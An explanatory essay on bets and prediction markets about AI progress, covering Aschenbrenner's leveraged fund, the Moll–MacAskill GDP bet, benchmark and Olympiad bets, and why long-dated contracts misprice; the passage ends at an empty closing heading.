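On 24 November Aschenbrenner sent investors a 167-page letter. The fund had stopped borrowing and short selling and was looking for a chief risk officer. "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," he wrote (quoted in Dina 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). He expects to sell short again one day and may borrow again, though less than before. He had already discussed new loans with banks, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational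 Awareness relaunch*.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts had become bolder and more specific. *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports several, including that Claude would do half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November 2027. He also predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together have revenue of more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and that full superintelligence would follow in 2028. He admitted that he had assumed the curve behind the Claude forecast and had not fitted it to data.

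He also expects more than 400 S&P 500 companies to end up worth little. But the fund doesn't sell short, so it can't profit directly from their decline, and its November portfolio reflected only the optimistic part of his forecast. Its largest position was Anthropic, which was newly listed.

### Right forecast, wrong size?

The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* sums up a common view of the July loss. Companies were still building data centers rapidly, as he had predicted, and the shares recovered soon after he had to sell. In November, Elon Musk similarly said that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence but that timing matters enormously when prices are so volatile.

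Simple arithmetic supports this view. Suppose the fund had held nothing but shares, with a leverage of 3 on 1 January, and had borrowed again to restore that leverage on 1 July. To match its results, the shares would have had to rise 146% in the first half of the year and fall 22% in July. Other investors could have held the same shares with more or less borrowing:

| Leverage on 1 January and 1 July | First half of 2026 | July | Result for the seven months |
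|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no borrowing) | +146% | −22% | +91% |
| 2 | +293% | −45% | +117% |
| 3 | +439% | −67% | +78% |
| 4 | +585% | −89% | −27% |
| 5 | +732% | Wiped out | −100% |

This leaves out interest, short sales, private holdings and margin calls. Even so, the same forecast and the same shares could have led to anything from a gain of 117% to ruin. An investor who borrowed nothing would have done better than the fund.

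The table also shows that borrowing increased the gains in the first half of the year as well as the losses in July. Without borrowing, the first-half return would have been 146%, which is still excellent, instead of 439%.

The other reading is that the forecast included the path of prices. An investor with a leverage of 4 is betting that AI shares won't fall 25% before the boom pays off, even if they haven't thought of it that way. Aschenbrenner's argument had always included a claim about other investors. He wrote in 2024 that the world would soon wake up to AGI, and suggested that someone might make 100 times their money if markets took it seriously. In July 2026 he needed other investors to keep taking it seriously for another month.

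The fund's position was too large, even allowing for the unlucky date. If a rescuer had kept the fund going through July without reducing its borrowing, it would have faced the October sell-off, in which several of its old holdings fell by more than a third. At a leverage of 3, the fund would not have survived. Anyone who thinks AI will overturn most of the economy within a few years should also expect share prices to swing violently. The Kelly formula gives a smaller position when volatility rises, unless the expected return rises even faster.

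The Kelly rule limits position size, and the Situational Awareness fund was probably well beyond that limit. At a volatility of 60%, even an investor who expected AI shares to beat cash by 50% a year should, under the rule, have held only about 1.4 times their own money in them. The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion* quotes the fund manager Cliff Asness as saying "You never go full Kelly," but wrongly takes full Kelly to mean chasing the highest possible return with no regard for risk.

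## Written bets on AI progress and growth

Aschenbrenner's fund lost two thirds of its value in a month when AI companies were still building as fast as he had predicted. A written bet can't fail this way, because its payoff depends on an event both sides described in advance, whatever other investors think in the meantime. But finding an event that captures the bettors' disagreement is harder than it sounds.

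### From a disagreement to a bet

Bettors need a measurable event to which they assign different probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano looked for one in 2021. Christiano thought it more likely than Yudkowsky did that AI would make the world economy double over a four-year period before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky would have won that bet only when the world was about to end, so they bet on a mathematics competition instead, although Christiano had never worked on computer theorem proving.

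After choosing an event, bettors need to agree on a data source, set odds between their two probabilities, and close loopholes that would let someone win on a technicality. Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Will MacAskill did all this on X in about two days in August 2026.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of the bets. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak, meaning the highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. MacAskill risks $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each risk $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. The stakes total $60,000 against $240,000.

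Most of the clauses close loopholes:

| Clause | What could happen without it | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Growth counts from the previous peak | Output falls from 100 to 85 in a recession and is back at 100 a year later, which is growth of 17.6% | Moll and Ho |
| Only humans count as people | Statisticians add AI systems to the population, and output per "person" drops | The fast-growth side |
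| GDP is adjusted for inflation | Prices rise 15% while output stands still | Moll and Ho |
| The stakes rise with consumer prices | Inflation makes the debt trivial by 2034 | The winner |
| If a release shows growth of 14.5–15.5%, the third official estimate decides | A first estimate of 15.1% settles the bet and later turns out to be 14.8% | Both sides |
| Later revisions don't reopen the bet | The loser asks for the money back years afterwards | The winner |

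Moll posted the clause about recessions and MacAskill posted the one about AI systems, so each closed a loophole that could have made him lose the bet. If the official series ends or the sides dispute the result, a neutral arbiter will decide, but they haven't chosen one. It would be easier to agree on an arbiter now, while nobody knows whom the choice would favor.

### What the 20% shows

The stakes imply a probability of 20%. If both men care only about the money, MacAskill's own estimate is at least that high and Moll's is at most that high. MacAskill might believe 21% or 80%, and Moll 19% or 0.1%. A few weeks after the bet, Moll and Imas wrote in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years.

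Both limits depend on w, which here is the value of a dollar if growth is rapid, relative to its value if growth is not. A bet at 4 to 1 breaks even when the probability of rapid growth is 1 ÷ (1 + 4w). If w is 0.5, because rapid growth makes everyone richer, the break-even probability is 33%, and Moll could accept the bet while thinking rapid growth 30% likely. If w is 2, the break-even probability is 11%.

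MacAskill may be in the second position. If he wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks. MacAskill has argued that large donors should save most of their money for an intelligence explosion, so he could have accepted the bet even if he thought his chance of winning was somewhat below 20%.

Alex Tabarrok, who coined the slogan "a bet is a tax on bullshit," wrote in *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that neither side was bluffing and that he would side with Moll.

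### Could AI transform the economy without 15% growth?

Moll could win this bet even if AI becomes as capable as its developers expect. He and Alex Imas, also an economist, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and they link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. But they expect long delays before new capabilities show up in GDP. They consider growth of 4–5% a year a more reasonable forecast, and say even that would be massive.

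Even much faster growth could fall short of the threshold. If US output per person grew by 10% a year from 2027 through 2033, it would almost double in seven years, compared with about 34 years at the usual rate of 2%. Most people would call that a transformation, yet MacAskill would lose. Moll and Imas quote a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. If that range is right, the fast-growth side should expect to lose unless growth reaches the very top of it.

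In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, the economist Charles Jones argues that one reason for delay is "weak links", the tasks AI can't yet do, which limit the value of the tasks it can. Suppose a firm's workers spend half their time designing products and half getting permits, and each product needs both. If AI makes design instantaneous, the firm can at most double its output. If the whole economy worked like this and took ten years to adapt, the doubling would add about 7% a year. If it adapted in four years, the doubling would add 19% a year and MacAskill would win. Jones expects AI to change the economy profoundly over decades, with growth perhaps above 5% a year once it has automated nearly all the weak links.

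Jones, who has since taken leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Only the paper's extreme scenario comes close to the threshold. In it, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and GDP grows by 15% a year. That figure is for total output, so if the population were still growing, output per person would rise by slightly less. Even in this scenario, the fast-growth side could narrowly lose in 2030 and would need growth to speed up a little more by 2033.

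Two people with the same AI timeline can also take opposite sides. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the forecaster Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, while the economist Matt Clancy said 10–20%. If both thought such automation had a 40% chance of arriving in time, they would give explosive growth 26% and about 6%. At 4 to 1 they should bet against each other, although they agree about when AI will arrive. (Their definition of explosive growth isn't the same as the bet's 15%, so this is only an illustration.)

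Finally, MacAskill's side loses, at least on paper, if AI causes a catastrophe before it causes a boom, as Yudkowsky expects. His side is much less likely to win without an AI boom. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and it is hard to see what besides AI could lift it 15% above its peak within a year.

The bet was still running in December 2026. Growth had not come near the threshold in any quarter. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) cites a forecast of 3–4% growth a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

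### Two bets on the world economy

Matthew Barnett, who has worked on AI forecasting with Besiroglu, made two similar bets in 2023, both described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if real gross world product exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043. The odds are again 4 to 1, which implies a 20% probability, but these bets require twice the growth, cover the whole world and run for twenty years. In the bet with Ted Sanders, Barnett also wins if the world's energy consumption jumps by 30%, which could help him if GDP statistics fail to capture what AI produces. Bryan Caplan, the other opponent, thinks hundreds of bottlenecks will slow AI down, above all regulators who take a decade to grant building permits. Caplan asks how world output could more than double in a year, but Barnett needs only a 30% rise to win.

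The loser's payment is tied to the stock market. If Caplan loses, he owes whatever $2,000 of S&P 500 shares bought in July 2023 are worth at the time, and if Barnett loses, he owes the value of $500 of those shares. Caplan's reason is that $2,000 would be trivial in a world where Barnett was right. But this also changes the odds. If shares rise tenfold in a boom and threefold otherwise, Barnett will win $20,000 or lose $1,500, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is 7%. The larger payment partly offsets the lower value of a dollar when everyone is rich.

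### Seven milestones that looked hard in 2022

Most bets on AI are about its abilities, because these change faster than economies. In April 2022 a forum post claimed there was more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which listed seven milestones. They offered to bet that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026, at even odds, or by 1 January 2030, at 3 to 1 in their favor.

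Barnett later went through the list and was shocked by his own reasoning:

| Milestone | What Barnett had missed |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | Random guessing already scores 25%, and scores were rising quickly |
| A single training run that uses 10^30 calculations or $1 billion of computing | Training runs had been doubling in size every six months, which was fast enough to lose |
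| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the hardest coding problems in APPS | Faulty programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that washes and puts away dishes at roughly human speed | Nothing: Barnett still thought this one was hard |
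| A Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

He had relied on other people's descriptions of the MATH test. It looked hard because the best published score was 6.9%, but the researchers had got that score with a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. He downloaded the problems only after a better model had done well on them.

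The structure of the bet made things worse for the side betting against the milestones. Suppose each milestone had a 25% chance of happening in time, independently of the others. The chance of at least two happening would then be 55%, so even someone who doubted every item on the list should have refused to bet against that outcome at even odds. If all seven depended on the same general advance in AI, so that either all or none would happen, the chance would be only 25%. Anyone betting on a group of milestones has to judge how closely they are linked as well as how hard each one is.

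Two people accepted the offer. Tomás B. put $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger put $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, years before either deadline, and both paid. About three years after the offer, AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones, but not the robot and car milestones.

Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet more often than not, but took it because at 3 to 1 he needed to win only a quarter of the time to break even. He hadn't claimed that AI would be slow to pass tests. He thought there was a huge gap between good test scores and a large effect on the economy, and he kept two timelines. Over two years, his median for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047.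 In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) gave 2047 as his median for the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, and about 2035 as the single most likely date.

In his interview with Patel, after the concession, Besiroglu still expected AGI no earlier than 2045, though he was convinced that explosive growth would come.

### Gold at the Olympiad

In their mathematics bet, Christiano and Yudkowsky staked only their reputations. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano proposed that if an AI did win gold, Yudkowsky should get twice as much credit as Christiano, because 16 is twice 8.

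Yudkowsky and Christiano had borrowed the test from an existing competition, which required the AI to be open source. Yudkowsky called that requirement a foolish obstacle and bet on technical ability alone. By early 2025, new models could attempt the 2024 problems, and traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the*, a play-money market about the bet, argued over whether that would count. A model trained after the 2024 Olympiad might have seen the answers. Christiano replied that the AI had to exist before the Olympiad it entered, so only the 2025 Olympiad could still settle the bet.

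In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet. The play-money market closed as "Yes" in December, after Christiano confirmed the result. On a real-money contract about the same question, with $1 million of trading, "Yes" fell to a tenth of a cent. That contract relied on the organizers of two particular prizes to declare a winner, so a trader who had correctly predicted the gold medals could still lose money on it.

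The medal was a poor measure of what Christiano had doubted. He had been more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problem, giving it a 4% chance of success, and neither model solved it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far harder than anything an AI had solved. Christiano might have won the bet, even with the same models, if the Olympiad had swapped one easy problem for a medium one.

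### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, agreed on a broader test. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets the terms, which require AI to be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses.

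Brundage needs a probability of winning above 20/22, or 91%, to come out ahead on average at these odds. Readers can infer almost nothing about Marcus's beliefs from the odds, because he comes out ahead on average if Brundage's probability is anywhere below 91%, and a note added to the announcement warns against trying. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage about* gave Brundage a 17% chance, at which he would lose about $16,000 on average. However, both men promised to donate their own stakes even if they win, so they are betting on who chooses the charities, and publicity may matter more to them than money.

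The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three of them require Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so he would lose if the judges rejected its work on all three of these, even if it completed every other task.

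The bettors gave these judges wide discretion. The judges can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They can also count a task that nobody has attempted if they think AI could do it at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work. This prevents Brundage from losing merely because no company tried to automate a task such as writing obituaries. But the result may then depend on the judges' taste, which neither side can forecast from AI's progress. After experts raised concerns, the bettors made one task more precise. AI must now convert the proofs in 20 out of 20 mathematics papers into a form that a computer can check, using only theorems already in the formal libraries or close to them. The bet is still running. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result gives Brundage a good argument on scientific discovery, if the judges accept mathematics as science.

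### When the measure and the change come apart

By late 2026 AI had gone from Olympiad problems to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, while the US economy was growing at about 3% a year. Anyone who bet in 2022 that AI would be slow to pass tests lost, but the explosive growth that some expected to follow soon after has not yet happened. The delay may be short, as MacAskill's side believes, but we can't tell from a milestone reached in 2025.

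The bettors in these cases mostly underestimated AI's test results, but forecasters don't always err in that direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters expected higher benchmark scores in 2025 than AI achieved. It also points out that people can have long timelines because they distrust benchmarks, not because they expect low scores. A benchmark bet between such a person and an optimist wouldn't test their disagreement, since both might forecast the same score.

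Bets on economic statistics have the opposite weakness, because the numbers can move for reasons unrelated to AI. Vasco Grilo and the forecaster David Manheim have bet on US unemployment in 2027. If the average rate exceeds 8%, Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice; otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice (Grilo, 2025). The bet is therefore favorable to Manheim only if he puts the probability above one third. Manheim said his forecast was based partly on short AI timelines and partly on pessimism about US economic policy, and that the bet was also a useful hedge. If he wins because of an ordinary recession, we will learn little about AI. The rate was about 4.2% in mid-2026, according to Interactive Brokers, so it would have to almost double for him to win.

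A bet's terms can also fail to cover the event the bettors had in mind. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two forum users put the probability of a crash before the end of 2026 at roughly 25% and 4%. They found a crash hard to define, so they used revenue thresholds, such as $400 million a year for Anthropic. Many people would call the fall in AI shares in July 2026 a crash, but Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was more than 80 times the threshold.

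### Why so many offers find no taker

Early in 2025, Grilo offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that there would be no superintelligent AI by the end of 2028, as judged by a Metaculus question. Anyone who thought superintelligence more likely than not by then could expect to profit. He messaged several prominent people who were worried about AI, but none took the bet, and he concluded that they probably didn't believe in short timelines.

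The people he was trying to reach had other explanations. One replied that money would do far less good after superintelligence arrived, perhaps by orders of magnitude, because most of the important decisions about AI safety would already have been made. If a dollar is worth w times as much with superintelligence as without it, a bet at even odds breaks even at a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + w). When w is a tenth, a bettor needs to be 91% sure of superintelligence by 2028, so someone who put it at 70% would be right to refuse.

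Others distrusted the wording of the Metaculus question, which asked how long it would take to get from "weak AGI" to superintelligence. A dispute about the definition of weak AGI could therefore cancel the bet. Metaculus might also close, or recognize superintelligence only years after it appeared, and Grilo would then win without having been right.

Grilo offered to move the deadline to make up for the risk that he would not pay. If superintelligence had a 60% chance of arriving in time and he then had an 80% chance of paying, the other side would still gain 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 8% of the stake on average. A later deadline can't help much if a dollar is worth a hundredth as much after superintelligence. Some people asked for the money in advance instead, as in Grilo's extinction bet with Greg Colbourn. One proposed taking $50,000 immediately and paying back $75,000 if AI could not automate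 a typical senior software engineer's job by 2031. Grilo declined, partly because $50,000 was a large share of his savings. He also expected AI to do most software engineering by then, so much of their disagreement about timelines disappeared once they discussed a concrete event. He doubted only that a growth explosion would follow.

Sometimes the odds don't fit the disagreement. Barnett and Besiroglu were answering someone who put the chance of dangerous AI at just over 30%, but their offer suited only people who gave the milestones more than 50% by 2026 or 75% by 2030. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI 30% should give the milestones much more. That is reasonable, but a reader could accept both numbers and still refuse to bet. They had also offered a series of two-year contracts for people who didn't want to wait until 2030.

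Small bets may not be worth the trouble, and large ones compete with financial markets. Thomas Kwa, a forum user, thought there was more than a 25% chance that world energy use would rise by 25% within a single year before 2035. Grilo offered to stake $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000, a bet that breaks even at a probability of exactly 25%. Kwa thought the bet was favorable but declined, saying that financial markets would probably offer better odds on something so unlikely and that a few hundred dollars was enough to start a good discussion.

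Public challenges to famous people are even less likely to be accepted. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk's forecasts in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong about*. Marcus later made an offer twenty times as large in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of*. Musk has not publicly accepted either. For someone with his wealth, even $10 million is a small gain compared with the embarrassment of losing to a critic.

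Grilo's suspicion that people say one thing and believe another is hard to rule out, and a commenter on Barnett's list suggested the same about LessWrong users. Dozens of them, perhaps hundreds, had short timelines and saw the 2022 offer, but only one took the even-odds version. The terms in that case were good, since those who accepted would have doubled their money within two years. Barnett thought most of them, like him, hadn't looked closely enough at the benchmarks to see how weak they were.

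## Bets that take years to settle

One reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 offer complained that the 2030 version paid too little for the wait. Anyone who accepted it risked $3 to win $1, tying up their money for almost eight years to earn 33%. That is only about 3.8% a year, even for a bettor who was certain to win. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded early, so their opponents did much better, but nobody could have counted on that. On an exchange, where both sides pay in full when they trade, the cost of waiting also distorts the price.

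### Prices at which nobody wants to trade

Suppose a contract settles in eight years and the exchange pays no interest on deposits. Safe investments elsewhere earn 4% a year, and everyone agrees the event has a 5% chance. A dollar received in eight years is worth 1 ÷ 1.04^8, or 73 cents, today. A "Yes" contract is worth 5% of 73 cents, just under 4 cents, and a "No" contract is worth 95% of 73 cents, or 69 cents.

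The two sides together put in the dollar that the winner collects, so if "No" buyers pay at most 69 cents, "Yes" buyers must pay at least 31. At any "Yes" price from 4 to 31 cents, nobody has a reason to trade. A price of 20 cents could therefore last for years even if every trader knew it was four times too high.

In general, let D be today's value of a dollar paid at settlement, and p the probability everyone believes. Nobody trades when

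pD < "Yes" price < 1 − (1 − p)D

The gap is 1 − D wide for any value of p. If traders all assign the event the same probability, a price of 20 cents on this eight-year contract is consistent with any probability from 0% to 27%.

People who disagree can still trade, but only if their probabilities differ by at least 1/D − 1:

| Years to settlement | "Yes" prices at which nobody trades, if everyone believes 5% | Smallest disagreement that allows a trade |
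|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 to 8.7 cents | 4 points |
| 3 | 4.4 to 15.5 cents | 12 points |
| 8 | 3.7 to 30.6 cents | 37 points |
| 18 | 2.5 to 53.1 cents | No disagreement is large enough |

Someone who gives an event 50% and someone who gives it 20% could not agree on a price for an eight-year contract. The table also flatters these markets, since many traders would otherwise own shares. Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* puts the average return on a random collection of shares at about 7% a year. At that rate, an eight-year trade requires a disagreement of 72 points. (All this assumes that traders hold their contracts to the end and value every dollar equally.)

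### How accurate are distant prices?

The cost of waiting for a contract to settle should push prices toward 50%. Maresca (2026) credits this argument to the economist Werner Antweiler in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* Suppose a "Yes" contract trades at 8 cents. A trader who puts the probability at 11% expects to make 3 cents on 8, a 37.5% return, which is just enough to justify waiting eight years. A trader who puts it at 5% also expects to make 3 cents, but has to put up 92 cents for "No", and the 3.3% return doesn't justify waiting even one year. Long shots therefore attract buyers more easily than sellers and end up overpriced.

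Page and Clemen found this pattern in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an early exchange. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to settlement but clearly biased further from it. Maresca puts the bias at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to fit an equation that predicts the log-odds of an event from the log-odds implied by its price. A slope of 1 means that prices are neither too close to 50% nor too far from it, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close. On Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before settlement to 1.32 more than a month ahead. With a slope of 1.32 and no other bias, events priced at 20 cents happen about 14% of the time. Whelan's *Research on Economics of Sports Betting* also lists a recent study of his which found that buyers of low-priced Kalshi contracts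 lose a lot of money.

Locked-up money can't be the whole explanation. Le's slope for political contracts was already 1.83 between two days and a week before settlement, when the lost interest is less than a tenth of a cent per dollar. Entertainment contracts showed no such compression even beyond a month. Le's data begin in 2021 and put everything longer than a month into one category, so they are weak evidence about a contract that runs for eight years.

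Maresca simulated trading in such contracts, using AI language models as traders. The contracts lasted either four days or two years, with or without interest, and Maresca knew the true probability of each event. The AI traders put 75% of their wealth into the four-day market but only 17% into the two-year market without interest. With interest, they put 62% into the two-year market. The longer wait moved prices by only 0.72 percentage points, while Antweiler's model predicts about six. Interest removed 83% of the loss in accuracy. The result suggests that a lack of traders harms long-dated markets more than a predictable bias does, though AI traders may be more rational than human ones, and two years is a short wait for many questions about AI.

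A football contract may be a real example of this. Nine months before a Super Bowl, the Seattle Seahawks had a 10.5% chance of winning according to Polymarket's price and 8.5% according to Kalshi's. Kalshi paid interest on the contract and Polymarket did not. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem* argues that Polymarket's price was probably wrong but that nobody could profit by correcting it. If 8.5% was right, a "No" contract on Polymarket cost 89.5 cents and was worth 91.5 on average, a gain of 2.2%. A safe investment at 4% a year would have earned 3% in the same nine months. The market was also so thin that about $30,000 would have bought every "No" contract on offer.

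### AGI contracts and the interest they pay

In October 2024, Kalshi began paying 4.05% interest on cash and open positions. By December 2026 the rate was 3.5%, and Kalshi paid it only to eligible US customers with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on events it selects. Its list in early 2026 consisted of elections, national leaders leaving office and a ceasefire in Ukraine, with nothing on AGI.

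Interest solves most of the problem for traders who would otherwise hold safe assets. If the exchange pays 3.5% and safe assets earn 4%, the range in which nobody trades the eight-year contract shrinks from 4–31 cents to about 5–9 cents. But the exchanges calculate interest on a position's current value. In Maresca's example, a trader who buys $500 of contracts earns interest on only $250 after their price halves.

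The contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 stood at 44 cents in the listing described earlier. With three years to run and no interest, that price would be consistent with traders sharing any probability estimate from 37% to 49%. With Kalshi's interest, the range narrows to 43% to 45%. Delay therefore has little effect on this price, and the settlement rule is a more serious problem. Solflare lists OpenAI as the source for verifying the outcome, so OpenAI decides whether it has succeeded. Its employees may also know about an announcement before other traders do. The Information reports that companies are rushing to stop staff from betting on confidential information.

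Other forecasts use different definitions of AGI:

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi and Polymarket, around the end of 2025 | OpenAI announces AGI in the following year | 11–15% |
| Manifold, around the end of 2025 | AGI arrives | Equally likely before and after 2036 |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | Median of September 2027 |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | First general AI | Median of November 2030 |

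The first two rows come from The Information. Manifold uses play money and Metaculus awards points, so their users don't forgo interest on money tied up in a bet, but they also have less reason to correct a forecast they consider wrong. On Metaculus, the middle half of the distribution for general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036. About a year earlier, the median was October 2033, according to the page for Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*. If general AI never arrives, the question is due to close on 24 December 2199, too late for the score to matter to today's forecasters.

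### What can go wrong before the winner collects

Exchanges take both stakes in advance, so a losing trader can't refuse to pay. An exchange can still fail, and Intrade closed in 2013. Most written bets have no such deposit. The growth bet between Moll and MacAskill, for example, has no escrow, so the winner depends on the loser being willing and able to pay as much as seven years from now.

Honest people may also be unable to pay, and the outcome that makes them owe money can also make them less able to pay it, which bankers call wrong-way risk. Suppose Priya bets Tom, a programmer, $1,000 at even odds that transformative AI will arrive by 2034. Tom will certainly have the money if it doesn't, but if it does, he may have lost his job, and there is only a 50% chance that he can pay. The probability of arrival must then be 67% for Priya to break even, even though Tom looks able to pay today.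 Tom faces the same risk if Priya keeps her savings in AI shares, which may have crashed if transformative AI hasn't arrived and she owes him money.

Paying the pessimist in advance, as in the bets on extinction, protects them from this risk, but the optimist then has to collect a debt years later.

The source of the data may disappear before the deadline. Under a rule Kalshi filed with the CFTC, the exchange decides on a fair split between the two sides if missing data make the outcome impossible to determine. A trader who was right could then receive only part of a dollar per contract. Barnett and Besiroglu tried to plan for such problems in their 2022 offer. They would price a training run at the lowest rate among Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud services, or whatever services had replaced them. If someone disputed whether a robot could put away dishes reliably, they would ask the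 relevant paper's first author by email.

Definitions can also go out of date. According to The Decoder, the Metaculus question on weakly general AI requires a single system that can, among other things, solve the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Forecasters once expected this by January 2026. The question was still open months after that date, when AI was already solving research problems in mathematics. Someone writing the criteria today would probably choose different tests, but changing them now would be unfair to people who have already made forecasts.

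### Can anyone judge a forecast after AGI?

Some Metaculus questions ask what the world will be like five years after AGI arrives. Forecasters expect world output to be growing by 7.4% a year and about 40% of Americans to have jobs, and they give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if someone can apply it in every outcome. Nobody could score the extinction forecast if humans were extinct, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% would get the best score they can ever receive by answering 0%.

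A LessWrong user proposed a forecasting tournament to be judged shortly after AGI arrives, when an AGI, or people with the help of one, might settle difficult questions cheaply and well. The user thought there was at least a 20% chance that legal contracts would survive long enough for the prizes to be paid.

Critics replied that a small chance of payment many years from now wouldn't persuade experts to do serious work. If there is an 80% chance that nobody ever judges a forecast, they argued, that is much like an 80% tax on the prize. The proposer disagreed, at least about futures in which everyone dies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone dies next week, and $50 invested today pays $70 the week after. The average payout is only $35, but someone who wouldn't have spent the $50 this week anyway loses nothing if they die and gains $20 if they live.

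The proposer is right about savings but wrong about work, because a forecaster who spends a month on research gives up that month however the future turns out. People who receive scores every few months can also learn from their mistakes, and the best of them can win enough to place larger bets. A single round of scoring after AGI prevents both, and a larger prize can't make up for that loss.

They also disagreed about what a prize would be worth. One critic expected money to be useless if AGI went badly and unnecessary if it went well, since a small sum might then buy luxury for a very long time. The proposer thought that growth might mostly benefit people who were already rich, and that someone who owned a millionth of the world's resources might still be glad to own more. The critic's w, the relative value of a dollar after AGI, is therefore close to zero, while the proposer's may be well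 above zero. A prize can motivate the proposer but not the critic, even if both have the same AI timeline.

### Protecting the stakes

Bettors can put both stakes in an index fund and give everything to the winner. Someone who would have owned the fund anyway loses no returns by waiting, so even people whose probabilities differ by only a few percentage points can bet. But each side has to put up the full stake at the start, which rules out anyone who wants to spend the money now, such as a donor who thinks AI safety work is urgent. Jeff Kaufman, who has made several such bets, warns in *Long Term Bets* that a shared account reduces the risk of cheating but doesn't remove it. He usually just confirms a bet by email with someone he trusts.

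Indexing a bet to inflation is easier, because neither side has to deposit anything. It preserves the payment's purchasing power but doesn't make up for the interest the money could have earned. At 2.5% inflation, a debt of $1,000 grows to $1,218 in eight years, while $1,000 in a safe account at 4% grows to $1,369. The bettors also need a price index that still exists and is meaningful after AI transforms the economy.

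The Long Now Foundation runs Long Bets, a betting service for people who don't trust each other. Both sides donate their stakes in advance, and the foundation passes the money to the winner's chosen charity. The loser can't refuse to pay, but the winner gets only the satisfaction of choosing the charity. The bets are at even odds, so a person who gives AGI a 20% chance and one who gives it 5% can't bet against each other, because both would want to bet against AGI. The essayist Gwern found about 41 favorable bets on the site, but few or none of the people on the other side accepted. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* concludes that the service had seen almost no activity for a decade.

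### Settling before the answer is known

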